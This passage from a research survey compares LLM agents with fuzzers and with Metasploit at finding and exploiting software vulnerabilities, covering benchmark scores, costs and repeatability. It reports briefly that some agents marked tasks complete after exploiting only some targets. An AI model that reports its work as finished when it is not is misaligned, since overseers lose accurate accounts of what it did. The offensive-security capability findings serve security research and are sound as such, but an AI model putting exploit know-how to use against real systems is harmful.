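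| Model | Cost limit | Triggered a crash | Also fixed it, with tests passing | Also stopped the fuzzer's original crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $10 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $10 | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $10 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

The last column helps show whether agents and fuzzers find the same bugs. GPT-5.4 found and fixed a bug in about two-thirds of the tasks, but only a third of those fixes also stopped the crash the fuzzer had found. So the agent usually found a different bug, or at least a different way to trigger a related one.

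Fuzzers had not necessarily missed the bugs that the agent found. The tasks use old versions of programs, which often contain several flaws at once, and OSS-Fuzz may have found many of them at another time. Checking this would require comparing each of the agent's crashes with the full record of OSS-Fuzz crashes for that project, and Shi and colleagues don't report such a comparison. A few of the patches also only added a check where the program crashed, without fixing the underlying mistake.

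The computing budgets are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues cite research in which fuzzers took a median of 324 days to reveal a vulnerability in OSS-Fuzz projects, whereas the agents in the newer test had 90 minutes. But the fuzzers were searching code that might have contained no reachable bug, while every task in the test contains at least one. The tests also favor fuzzers in a way that the scores don't show, because fuzzers had already found every bug in them. A fuzzer would therefore score 100% by definition, and the tests leave out any bug that an agent could find and a fuzzer could not.

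Both groups checked whether models did better on bugs that became public before their training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 11.9% of the older CyberGym bugs and 12.5% of the newer ones, so memory doesn't seem to have helped it. GPT-4.1 reproduced 9.7% of the older bugs and 5.6% of the newer ones, and in the newer test GPT-5.2 fell from 21.7% to 13.0%. Neither fall was statistically significant, but GPT-4.1's lower figure is based on only eight successes in 142 tasks, so even a fairly large effect could go undetected. Neither group ran this check on the models with the highest scores.

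### Reaching the same code as a fuzzer

Reaching a particular piece of code is a smaller task than finding a bug, and easier to measure. *SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a fuzzer to choose which code to reach. The researchers ran AFL++, a successor to AFL, on 16 programs and noted when it reached a new branch, meaning one outcome of a decision in the code. In each of 60 tasks, they gave agents the source code and asked for an input that would reach the same branch as the fuzzer. The fuzzer's input showed that each task was possible, but the agents never saw that input.

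In one version of the test the agent had to work out the input purely by reading. In the other it could submit attempts and receive a score for how close it had come. Seven models, all running in the Claude Code scaffold, completed both versions:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the function that contains the branch | 62.6% | 75.2% |
| Reached the branch itself | 19.3% | 36.4% |
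| Best single model (Qwen3.8-Max), reaching the branch | 50.0% | 55.0% |

Agents reached the target function more often than they met the exact condition for taking the target branch. With feedback, 163 of the 420 attempts reached the function but not the branch, and 104 never reached the function. Results also varied greatly between programs. The agents solved every task in the encryption library mbedTLS and none in jq, a tool for processing data, although some programs supplied few tasks.

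A fuzzer would again score 100%, because the researchers chose their targets from the branches it had reached. This overstates its ability, since it was free to reach any new branch. If the researchers had named a branch in advance and given the fuzzer the same 24 hours and single processor as each agent, it might often have failed. They didn't try this, so the test is better for comparing agents with each other than with fuzzers.

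The result probably also understates what agents can do. The seven models came from DeepSeek, GLM, Kimi and Qwen, with none from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and each had one attempt per task. The scaffold also had a large effect. Kimi-K2.6 reached 35.0% of the branches when run in the Claude Code scaffold but only 3.7% in Terminus 2. Memorisation is unlikely to have helped much, since no public document lists the inputs that reach these branches.

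### Searching where fuzzers have slowed down

Agents could be more useful if they find bugs after a fuzzer has stopped making progress. SWE-Test also tested this, by fuzzing 11 programs for 72 hours and then giving the resulting inputs to agents using five models, which continued for 12 hours each with no particular target.

The best model, a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, closed on average 31% of the gap between the fuzzer's coverage and full coverage. (If the fuzzer had covered 60% of a program, this would mean about another 12 percentage points.) The figure ranged from 14% for the image library libjpeg to 71% for SQLite. Together the five models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs, including both ordinary errors and security flaws, and the researchers confirmed each one by hand. One model found no bugs, and the best found seven.

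The researchers chose 72 hours because coverage rises quickly at first and then levels off, so a fuzzer would probably have gained little from another 12 hours. But they did not run the fuzzer for those extra hours, or try a different fuzzer or a new harness. The language model's gain over a fuzzer that has slowed down is therefore plausible, but they did not measure it.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in projects that OSS-Fuzz already tests. They graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level scale, from an ordinary crash (level 1) to full control of the program's execution (level 5). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 reached level 1 in 150 to 175 cases and level 2 in about 100, and each reached level 3 only once. Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at levels 1 and 2, a few at levels 3 and 4, and ten at level 5.

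Those 595 crashes came from roughly 8.5% of the entry points, in software that fuzzers test all the time. The number of distinct bugs is probably smaller, because different entry points can lead to the same flaw. When Wang and colleagues ran agents on the latest versions of 431 OSS-Fuzz projects, GPT-5 triggered 56 crashes, but people who examined them confirmed only 22 separate new vulnerabilities. GPT-4.1 triggered 16 crashes and found seven vulnerabilities, four of which GPT-5 also found. In both experiments, fuzzers had already been testing the software for months or years, and the models can't have learned of the new bugs from published reports in their training data. Neither experiment shows what a fuzzer would have found if someone had spent the agents' budget on better harnesses.

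A third approach gives the agent old bug reports as clues. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, used it on V8 and other JavaScript engines. Their agent works out from a report what mistake the programmers made, looks for places where they might have made the same mistake, and writes test code to check. An ordinary fuzzer instead starts from an old input and alters it.

Big Sleep found a bug in one of V8's compilers, which stored a count in too few bits, so large values were cut short. Park and Yun's agent later found the same mistake in another V8 compiler, where the code looked quite different and the input had to be in a different language. A fuzzer making small changes to the input that triggered the first bug would have had almost no chance of triggering the second.

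In about a month, the system worked through roughly 750 old reports and found 40 bugs in V8, three of which other people had already reported. Developers had fixed 28 by the time of the paper, and Google paid $35,000 for four of them. Six of the 40 affected only experimental features. Using V8's old bugs as clues, the system also found 14 bugs in Safari's JavaScript engine and five in Firefox's, including one duplicate.

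Many of these were logic errors. On some processors, V8 rounded certain numbers incorrectly. This doesn't crash the program, so an ordinary fuzzer doesn't detect it. Fuzzers that run the same code in two ways and compare the results can catch some of these errors, but Park and Yun did not run one alongside their agent. Other bugs on their list made V8 fail one of its internal checks, which an ordinary fuzzer would detect if it generated the right input. The V8 team's fuzzers had found one of the three duplicates a day before the agent's report arrived. A developer still thanked the researchers for the report, because the fuzzers' output had not explained what was going wrong.

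The old reports seem to have helped. With them, and $1,000 for each run, the agent found three, two and four bugs at high, medium and low reasoning effort. Without them, it found one, one and none. These numbers are too small to prove much by themselves, but the agent also repeated more of its work when it had no reports to direct it. A simpler design, with one agent instead of four specialised ones, found eight bugs on the same budget at high effort, or about $124 per bug. Nobody has published a comparable figure for fuzzing V8.

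This method needs a long public history of detailed bug reports, which V8 has and most programs lack. It also needed a strong model in Park and Yun's tests. They used Claude Opus 4.6. Gemma 4, an open-weight model, found no bugs from 100 old reports, and GLM-5.1 found one bug from 27 reports.

### Systems that combine fuzzers and models

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and fix software flaws without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs. The systems detected 86% of them in the 2025 final, up from 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. The two rounds used different flaws, so the increase is only a rough measure of progress. The competition scored whole systems, most of which used both fuzzers and language models, so the scores don't show how much each contributed.

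The team that came fourth later took its system apart to find out. Sheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *FuzzingBrain V2*, rebuilt their entry and tested it on the 40 planted flaws in C and C++ programs from the final. A model reads the code and lists suspicious places, a second step discards the ones that look harmless, and an agent writes inputs for the rest. Two fuzzers help. One runs in the background on the whole program, using starting inputs that a model has written. The other tests the agent's inputs for each suspicious place and makes variations of the ones that fail. The researchers removed one part at a time:

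| Version | Flaws found, out of 40 | Hard flaws found, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 36 | 9 |
| No background fuzzer | 35 | 8 |
| No tools to show what the program did when it ran | 28 | 1 |
| No fuzzer for the suspicious places | 19 | 0 |

The background fuzzer was the first to find 21 of the 36 flaws, but removing it reduced the total by only one. The rest of the system found nearly all the same flaws without it, though it took about twice as long. Removing the second fuzzer reduced the total from 36 to 19. This larger loss is harder to interpret because the system could no longer test the inputs that the agent had written, so it lost the agent's work as well as the fuzzer's. The 19 flaws are best read as those a fuzzer can find quickly when a model supplies its starting inputs.

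Those starting inputs weren't enough to find the harder flaws. One appeared only when a program read a time with 60 in the seconds place, which happens when timekeepers add a leap second. The program accepted only certain leap seconds that had really occurred. The agent learned from a record of the program's execution that the program was rejecting its inputs, and tried historical leap seconds until one was accepted. To trigger another flaw, which no other system found, the agent had to encrypt its input correctly with a key it had read in the source code. Coverage feedback does little to guide a fuzzer towards either flaw.

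Sheng and colleagues compare the 36 flaws their new system found with 29 for Team Atlanta, which won the competition, and 14 for their own original entry. The comparison is unequal because they gave the new system the harness and sanitizer that would reveal each flaw, whereas the competitors had to try all the combinations. They also used newer models, and because they had taken part in the final, they may have designed the new version with the final's flaws in mind. Their comparison with Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, is somewhat fairer. Claude Code received the same information about harnesses and sanitizers, plus up to two hours of human guidance for each task, and found 26 flaws. Memorisation is unlikely to explain these results, because the training data of Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in both systems, ended in May 2025, before the final.

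The whole test cost about $1,800, or $50 per flaw found. The researchers then ran the system on current software, at about $200 per project, and found 41 apparently new vulnerabilities in 19 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 26 and fixed 23 when the paper appeared, though its abstract gives 29 vulnerabilities in 12 projects, all confirmed and fixed. One of the vulnerabilities was in a library that converts text between formats. The existing OSS-Fuzz harness always gave the library plenty of memory for its output. The system wrote a new harness that gave it very little, which produced a confirmed memory error within 12 minutes.

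### Which bugs each approach finds

The experiments suggest a rough division of labour.

| Type of bug | Approach with the better record | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A crash that small changes to ordinary inputs can trigger, in code that a harness reaches | Fuzzer | FuzzingBrain's background fuzzer found six planted flaws in under half a minute each |
| A crash that needs several exact conditions at once | Agent that can test its inputs | The leap-second flaw and the other hard flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge |
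| A crash in code, or under settings, that existing harnesses don't test | Fuzzer with a harness written by a model | OpenSSL, cJSON and the text-conversion library |
| A known mistake repeated elsewhere in different-looking code | Agent | V8's compilers |
| A wrong result without a crash | Agent, though fuzzers that compare two results can find some | V8's rounding error |
| A failure that needs several separate inputs in the right order | Neither, in these tests | FuzzingBrain missed a planted flaw of this kind because it handles one input at a time |

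The first row of the table may be the most common case in a project that nobody has fuzzed before. In such a project, it makes sense to run a fuzzer first and then use the agent for what remains, because a fuzzer costs little per input and its reports are easy to check.

Long inputs may also favour fuzzers, but the evidence is older. In CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 reproduced 55.3% of the flaws that needed fewer than ten bytes of input, but about 10% to 15% of those that needed more than a hundred. An agent often has to build a long file from scratch, while a fuzzer can start with a valid one and change a few bytes. Some models now score above 80% on the same test. About two-thirds of its flaws need more than a hundred bytes of input, so these models must handle long inputs much better than Claude Sonnet 4 did.

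Nearly all the bugs in these tests are memory errors in C and C++, the kind fuzzers are best at finding. The tests include hardly any flaws in web applications or access control, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes would find almost none of those. Agents might do much better, but their reports of such flaws are harder to check than reports of memory errors.

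## Experiments that compare language models with exploit libraries at using known bugs

Exploit libraries don't find new flaws, so a comparison between a library and an agent has to use known ones (N-days). The best-known comparison is *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024), which reported that an agent built on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a small set of known flaws, while Metasploit and ZAP, a web application scanner, scored 0%. The result is much more informative about GPT-4 than about Metasploit.

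### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

Fang and colleagues chose 15 flaws in open-source software. Most were in web applications or WordPress plugins, but others were in a Python package and a tool for running containers. Fourteen came from CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and one from an academic paper. The agent was a simple program of 91 lines that could use a web browser, a command line, a code interpreter and a search engine. It received the published description of each flaw and had five attempts at each.

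GPT-4 succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87%. With so few flaws tested, the true rate for similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. Only 40% of GPT-4's individual runs succeeded. GPT-3.5 and eight open-weight models never succeeded.

When the researchers withheld the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the flaws (7%). It correctly identified the flaw in five cases, so it also had difficulty exploiting flaws it had found.

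The agent cost $3.52 per run, or $8.80 per success counting failed runs. Fang and colleagues compared the cost per success with $25 for a human expert, assuming half an hour's work at $50 an hour. They did not compare it with the cost of using Metasploit, which is free and takes little time to use when it has a suitable module.

The paper also doesn't say whether Metasploit had a module for any of the 15 flaws. If it had none, it was bound to score 0%. Eleven of the flaws had become public less than three months before the paper appeared, and several were in little-known programs. Metasploit gains only about 200 modules a year, while researchers report thousands of vulnerabilities, so it probably had modules for few of the 15.

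The researchers also tested Metasploit unfairly. They treated it as a scanner, which has to discover a flaw without help, and wrote that it cannot exploit flaws autonomously. But GPT-4 scored 87% only when it had a description of the flaw. A Metasploit user with the same description would search the catalogue for that flaw and run the module if there was one. Fang and colleagues don't report doing this. They also couldn't run the two tools on several of the flaws, including those in Python packages, yet the tools' score of 0% appears to cover all 15.

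A fairer comparison would report how many of the flaws had a module and how often those modules worked.

### Could the agent have copied its exploits?

Security researcher Chris Rohlf raised a different objection in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024). Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, most of them only a few lines long. The official US vulnerability database linked to each exploit, and the agent could search the web. Rohlf concluded that GPT-4 was good at joining existing pieces of code, but that the experiment gave no evidence that it could write its own exploits.

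He also gave GPT-4 the description of one flaw without web access, and it failed. The description lacked a detail that the public exploits contained. This was a single informal test, without the agent's tools or repeated attempts.

If Rohlf is right, the agent, much like a Metasploit user, looked up an exploit that somebody else had written. But it searched the whole internet, where there are more exploits and nobody checks their quality. The gap between 87% and 0% would then mostly reflect the many flaws that have a public exploit somewhere but no Metasploit module. Finding such code, adapting it and getting it to run is still useful work that a person would otherwise have to do.

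Rohlf showed that the agent could have accessed the exploits, but not that it used them. GPT-4 succeeded on nine of the 11 flaws that became public after its training data ended, which makes memorisation unlikely but doesn't rule out searching. The drop to 7% without descriptions doesn't show whether the agent found exploits or wrote its own, since an agent with no description also doesn't know what to search for. Records of the runs could settle the question, but the researchers did not release them. They also withheld their prompt from the public version of the paper at OpenAI's request.

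Other specialists were doubtful. Alex Bazhaniuk, chief technology officer of the security company Eclypsium, told The Stack that the paper contained "no real evidence". The lead author did not reply to The Stack's message. In an interview for IBM (Gregory, 2024), Shanchieh Yang of the Rochester Institute of Technology described language models as a "co-pilot" that still needed human instruction, and wondered whether the agent had really worked without any.

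Two months later, the same research group published a follow-up, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024). On 14 real flaws that the agents had not been told about, a team of agents did up to 4.3 times better than earlier designs. The result suggests that the first agent's 7% was partly due to its simple design, but it doesn't show whether that agent had copied its exploits.

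### Agents that use Metasploit

Later researchers have given agents access to the library. In *APT-Agent*, Li, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) built a system in which GPT-4o chooses and runs Metasploit modules. They tested it on seven services, such as a web server and a database, on Metasploitable 2, a virtual machine made deliberately vulnerable for security training. Metasploit can exploit all seven. Each run ended when the system stole a particular file or reached its step limit.

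APT-Agent succeeded in 59 of 70 runs, or 84.29%. It stole the file in all ten runs on one service and in at least seven of ten on each of the others. Li and colleagues compared it with two earlier systems, both also running on GPT-4o:

- Script Kiddie works through a chain of prompts without human help. It succeeded in 48.57% of runs.
- PentestGPT keeps a tree of tasks and advises a human tester, who carries out the work. It succeeded in 18.57% of runs.

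PentestGPT scored low partly because of the test's rules. The operator could only copy and paste or give simple prompts based on PentestGPT's advice, and a run failed if it needed more than three interventions. These rules kept human skill out of the results, but they also removed much of the human help that PentestGPT is designed to use.

Li and colleagues don't make clear whether either earlier system drew on Metasploit. APT-Agent did, and it also had a list of 3,253 valid modules for checking the model's choices. Some of its lead may therefore come from better access to the library. The researchers' tests of APT-Agent with parts removed are easier to interpret:

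| Version of APT-Agent | Successful runs, out of 70 |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 59 |
| Without correction of module names | 50 |
| Without a record of earlier commands and their results | 46 |
| Without either | 38 |

In these tests, 16 of the 53 modules that GPT-4o tried to run did not exist. The model had made up plausible names, a mistake that a person browsing Metasploit's catalogue wouldn't make. The correction step matched ten of the made-up names to real modules.

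APT-Agent's success rate can't be compared with the 0% that Fang and colleagues report for Metasploit. Metasploit probably had few usable modules, if any, for the flaws they tested, while Li and colleagues chose only services that it could exploit. The test was also easy in other ways. The target, Metasploitable 2, is a popular training machine, so GPT-4o may have learned about it from public guides. Where an attack involved guessing a password, the researchers supplied a short list that contained the right one. In two of the failed runs, the exploit worked, but APT-Agent could not use the connection it had opened to the target.

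Newer models can manage more of this work by themselves, but they don't always use the library well. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, tested several systems on 120 vulnerable set-ups from the public Vulhub collection. (They are not the Wang and Shi who led CyberGym.) The best existing system was Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.5, even though it hadn't been adapted for penetration testing. Most of the specialised systems rarely got further than obtaining an exploit.

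Claude Code had access to the usual security testing tools, including Metasploit, but often wrote its own scripts. Sometimes it looked for an exploit in Metasploit, downloaded something from GitHub instead, and then abandoned that to write new code for a different target. The researchers suspect this happened because specialised tools appear too rarely in the model's training data.

Their own system, CheckMate, adds classical planning, an older AI technique. The planner keeps a list of known facts and a list of possible actions, and each action has conditions that must be true before it can be used. For example, if a scan shows that the target runs a certain application, the Metasploit modules for that application become available as actions. The language model chooses an available action and carries it out. The system turns the result into new facts, and the planner updates the list of available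 actions.

CheckMate gained a command prompt with an ordinary user's rights on 88% of the targets. The researchers report that its success rate was over 20% higher than Claude Code's. On 20 tasks that both systems solved, CheckMate took an average of 7.75 minutes and $0.68, roughly half Claude Code's time and cost. Claude Code could also use Metasploit, so having the library was not enough to match CheckMate's success rate. But CheckMate had both a planner and a set of prepared actions, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

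In *Hackers or Hallucinators*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found more direct evidence that tested exploits help. They ran 13 open-source penetration-testing systems and two general coding agents on a common set of challenges. On a challenge with a known flaw, about 57% of runs identified the right flaw but failed to produce a working exploit. A module in a library such as Metasploit would supply that exploit.

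Extra reference material did not always help, however. When Peng and colleagues removed the collections of security knowledge that six of the systems consulted, three of the systems scored higher, including one that rose from 42 points to 57. Searches had often returned material about the wrong software, which misled the agents. The collections helped reliably only when they contained tested exploits for the specific flaw. In a separate test on one system, a larger set of tools made little difference.

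### Exploits that the agent has to write

Several newer experiments measure more directly whether an agent can write an exploit itself.

In March 2026, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic described an exploit that Claude Opus 4.6 had written for a flaw in Firefox. The exploit worked only in a test environment that lacked some of the browser's protections. Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, but several hundred attempts to exploit the flaws it had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine produced only two working exploits. A month later, Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

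According to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the company's own documentation, the model being tested starts with 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found. Without the two easiest bugs, Mythos Preview's rate of full success falls to 4.4%, so most of its 181 exploits probably used those two bugs. Both models had those bugs to work with, so the improvement between them is still very large, but Mythos Preview could not exploit most Firefox flaws at will.

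*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) is a wider test, with 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and had two hours to turn these into an exploit that could read a secret value on the target. Another agent reviewed the record of each successful run and rejected the run if the first agent had used a different flaw or reproduced a known public exploit. This review addresses the main objection to the GPT-4 experiment, although a language model acting as judge can make mistakes.

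| Model | Flaws exploited, out of 898 | Cost per exploit, including failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | Not reported |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | About $260 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | About $420 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | About $1,300 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | About $680 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | About $440 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | About $1,400 |

The costs are the average cost per task multiplied by 898 and divided by the number of successes. Opus 4.7 stopped after 14 minutes on average, so its score may understate its ability. The ranking also varied with the type of software. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 flaws in the Linux kernel, while Mythos Preview exploited 12.

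These results are for software with its standard defences switched off. Success rates fell substantially when the defences were on, but the models still exploited some of the flaws.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents 41 known flaws in V8, each with a description and the patch that fixed it, and kept the defences on. Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who exploits such a flaw in the version of V8 it is using. Mythos Preview gained full control of the program on 18 of the 41. Eight models that were publicly available at the time could usually reach the flawed code and often make it crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 gained full control, on one flaw and only when it ran in OpenAI's own coding tool.

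Lee and Brumley used ordinary programs to check each stage of an exploit, so their results don't depend on a language model's judgement. The results show that counting crashes can be misleading, because models that seem almost equally good at triggering a flaw may differ greatly in how well they can exploit it.

Mythos Preview exploited 44% of the V8 flaws in this test but only 21% of those in ExploitGym, even though the defences were turned off in ExploitGym. The rates probably differ because Lee and Brumley chose different flaws, supplied the patch and limited the number of steps instead of the time. Success rates from different exploit tests are therefore not comparable. Nie and colleagues found the same problem throughout research on security agents.

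Anthropic worked with the researchers on both tests because no existing public test of exploit writing was hard enough for Mythos Preview. ExploitGym's authors also include OpenAI and Google employees, but its academic authors designed the benchmark. Epoch AI, which combines several cybersecurity tests into one index, provides some outside support. It found that Mythos Preview was a big improvement at exploiting flaws. The people who had doubted this were describing an earlier version of the model.

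Mythos Preview is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. The company has since reported that Mythos 5.1 equals or exceeds Mythos 5 on its internal cybersecurity tests. In the same document, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 does much better than Opus 5 on nearly all the cybersecurity tests, including Firefox 147, ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

### From a published patch to a working exploit

Attackers can find a flaw by comparing the patched version of a program with the old one, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. This used to take specialists a long time. The security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days in 2020, and 16 of them took a month or more to exploit.

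*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic timed its models on this task, using 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel. For Firefox, the models received the source code changes but no advisory. For Windows, whose source code is secret, they received Microsoft's public advisory, the compiled program before and after the patch, and a partial reconstruction of the code. The models had no internet access in either test, so they couldn't have downloaded a public exploit.

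| | Firefox, 18 patches | Windows kernel, 21 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws triggered by Opus 4.8 | 11 | 15 |
| Flaws triggered by Mythos Preview | 14 | 18 |
| Mythos Preview's first crash | About 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Working exploits by Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Working exploits by Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview completed its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 each, and let a user with few rights take full control of the machine. None of the other models produced a Windows exploit. For the Firefox flaws, the median time between publishing a fix and releasing it to users was 19 days. Windows Autopatch, one of the faster update systems, takes about a week to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's devices.

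Microsoft had rated 14 of the Windows flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of them and fully exploited one rated "Exploitation Unlikely". Xiao and colleagues argue that such ratings are based on the assumption that attackers are human and may need to change.

The times are optimistic in some respects. Each is the fastest of three attempts on a flaw, and the Windows times leave out about two hours of automatic preparation by the researchers. Anthropic's security specialists had also built the test environment, which showed the model whether each attempt had worked. The Firefox test used only the JavaScript engine, so a real attacker would still have to get past the browser's other defences. The Windows exploits work only for someone who can already run code on the machine. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection,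 which may take longer than writing the exploit.

Memorisation is unlikely in the Windows test, because all 21 flaws became public after the models' training data ended. Xiao and colleagues don't say this about the Firefox flaws, whose fixes had been public for at least 90 days.

### Stored exploits and new ones

All these experiments compare, in different ways, prewritten exploits with ones that an agent writes as needed. The result depends heavily on how many of the chosen flaws have a module in the exploit library. If all of them do, the agent's main contribution will be to pick the right module.

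An agent that can write an exploit within hours has a clear advantage on the day a patch comes out, because there is usually no module for the flaw yet. Once somebody has contributed a module, every user can run it at almost no cost. At the prices in Anthropic's test, a tester checking 100 Windows machines for the same flaw would spend about $2,000 to write one exploit and reuse it, or about $200,000 to write a new one for each machine.

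An exploit written by an agent can be stored like any other. An agent could write a Metasploit module, which volunteers could review and add to the library. Agents would then speed up the library's growth as well as compete with it.

However, a new exploit may be less dependable than a Metasploit module with a reliability rank and a list of tested systems. Xiao and colleagues checked each exploit only on the vulnerable version the model had worked with, so it might fail on a machine with a slightly different version or configuration. An agent could try to adapt the exploit, whereas a Metasploit user whose module doesn't fit has to edit the code by hand or find another way in.

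An agent that can use an exploit library and write its own exploits does the least work if it searches the library first and writes an exploit only when it finds nothing suitable. Researchers could measure how much the library adds by running the same agent with and without Metasploit, on some flaws that have modules and some that don't.

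## How consistent language models are when a test is repeated

The GPT-4 agent that Fang and colleagues compared with Metasploit exploited 87% of the flaws it was tested on within five attempts, but only 40% of its individual runs succeeded. Whether that counts as reliable depends on the kind of reliability needed. Repeatability means that an attempt that worked once works again under the same conditions. Accuracy means that reported flaws are real. Agreement means that different runs, or different models, find the same flaws. An agent can have one without the others. For example, if every flaw it reported were real but no two runs found the same one, it would have perfect accuracy and no agreement.

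### Repeating the same attack

In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?*, independent researcher Erdem (2026) measured repeatability by running four models 100 times each against a practice server with three deliberate weaknesses: a web shop with a database flaw, a login with an easily guessed password and a file server that showed confidential files to anyone. A run was a full success if the model exploited all three within 25 steps.

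| Model | Exploited all three | Exploited one or two | Exploited none | Why runs fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 | 7 | 8 | 8 gave up almost at once, 7 ran out of steps |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 | 8 | 31 | Service outages cut short all 39 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 | 44 | 0 | 23 ran out of steps, 21 stopped too soon |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 | 54 | 21 | 52 stopped too soon, 20 gave up almost at once, 3 ran out of steps |

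In many of these failures, the model stopped too early. Qwen2.5-Coder often marked the task complete after exploiting only one or two services. Gemini exited early eight times, each time after a scan suggested that the server was offline. A scaffold that checked the results before letting the model stop might prevent many such failures without a better model.

Claude's score is a poor measure of the model because Anthropic's servers were overloaded during the test and Erdem's software didn't retry the failed requests. All 58 runs without such an error were full successes. An earlier draft of the paper counted the errors as safety refusals, but Erdem corrected this after checking the logs.

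The ranking of the other models is also doubtful. All four were old or small by the time of the test in March 2026. Erdem meant to give them the same temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, but Claude ran at 1.0 and the rest at 0.3. Qwen2.5-Coder had its whole conversation as input, while the others had only about the last five exchanges. The instructions named the tools to use and the order of the attack, and the software prompted any model that got stuck. A stronger model might be much more consistent on this server, and any of these models might be less consistent on a harder target.

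A model can behave differently from run to run and still get similar results. In 100 runs, GPT-4o-mini went through the attack phases in 98 different sequences, and its 56 fully successful runs each followed a different one.

Short tests can be misleading when results vary this much. A model with a true success rate of 56% has about a 95% chance of succeeding in three to eight of ten runs. The security company TrustedSec made 100 attempts at each challenge for this reason, as it explains in *Benchmarking Self-Hosted LLMs for Offensive Security*. With ten attempts, the difference between a 10% and a 30% success rate is one success versus three. Erdem recommends at least 30 runs, which still leaves a margin of error of about ±18 percentage points.

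An agent can also get similar totals in two runs while succeeding on partly different flaws. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known Linux kernel flaws in two full runs. It reproduced 56 in the first run and 52 in the second, but only 45 in both. A third attempt at the 37 flaws it had failed to reproduce twice added one success, and later attempts added none. If every flaw had had an equal and independent chance of being reproduced in each run, the two runs together would have reproduced about 79 flaws instead of 63. Luck seems to have decided the result for about 19 of the 100 flaws. The agent could reproduce most of the others either repeatedly or not at all.

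### Why Metasploit's ranks are a different measure

Metasploit separates its Low and Average ranks at a 50% success rate, so Qwen2.5-Coder would rank Low and the other three models would rank Average or better.

However, Metasploit's percentages are for one exploit across many machines, while Erdem's are for one unchanging server. A Metasploit exploit with a 50% success rate might work every time on half of the machines and never on the others, in which case repeating it would be useless. On Erdem's server, a second attempt could succeed after the first had failed. The agents also had to scan the server, choose what to attack and decide when they had finished, much of which a Metasploit user does before running a module. Metasploit's ranks also partly reflect whether an exploit might crash the target, which Erdem's score ignores.

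A closer comparison would run a suitable Metasploit module 100 times on the same server. For weaknesses this simple, the module would probably work nearly every time or not at all. Giving an agent such modules does not make the agent as consistent as the modules. APT-Agent, which chose Metasploit modules with GPT-4o, failed in 11 of its 70 runs, although Metasploit could exploit every target.

### How many reports are true

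An agent's reports can be as accurate as a fuzzer's if they have to pass the same kind of test. All 112 sanitizer-checked reports on Firefox were correct, which suggests an underlying false-positive rate below about 3%. Carlini and colleagues also found no false positives in FFmpeg after several hundred runs that cost roughly $10,000.

Accuracy is lower where no reliable check can confirm or reject every report. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives results for Mythos Preview on 281 open-source projects. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks tried several models on its own products. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, tested 24 combinations of model and scaffold on a web service written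 in TypeScript, a language in which memory errors are rare. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, turned old security fixes into rules, had models search 14 projects for code that broke them, and then tried to confirm the findings by running the code.

| Search | Check before the report counted | Reports judged false |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 on Firefox (Carlini and colleagues) | Sanitizer | 0 of 112 |
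| Mythos Preview on 281 projects (Help Net Security) | Sanitizer for memory errors, weaker checks for logic errors | 174 of the 1,900 that outside firms reviewed (9.2%) |
| Several models on one company's products (Axios) | Not stated | About 30% at first, then fewer |
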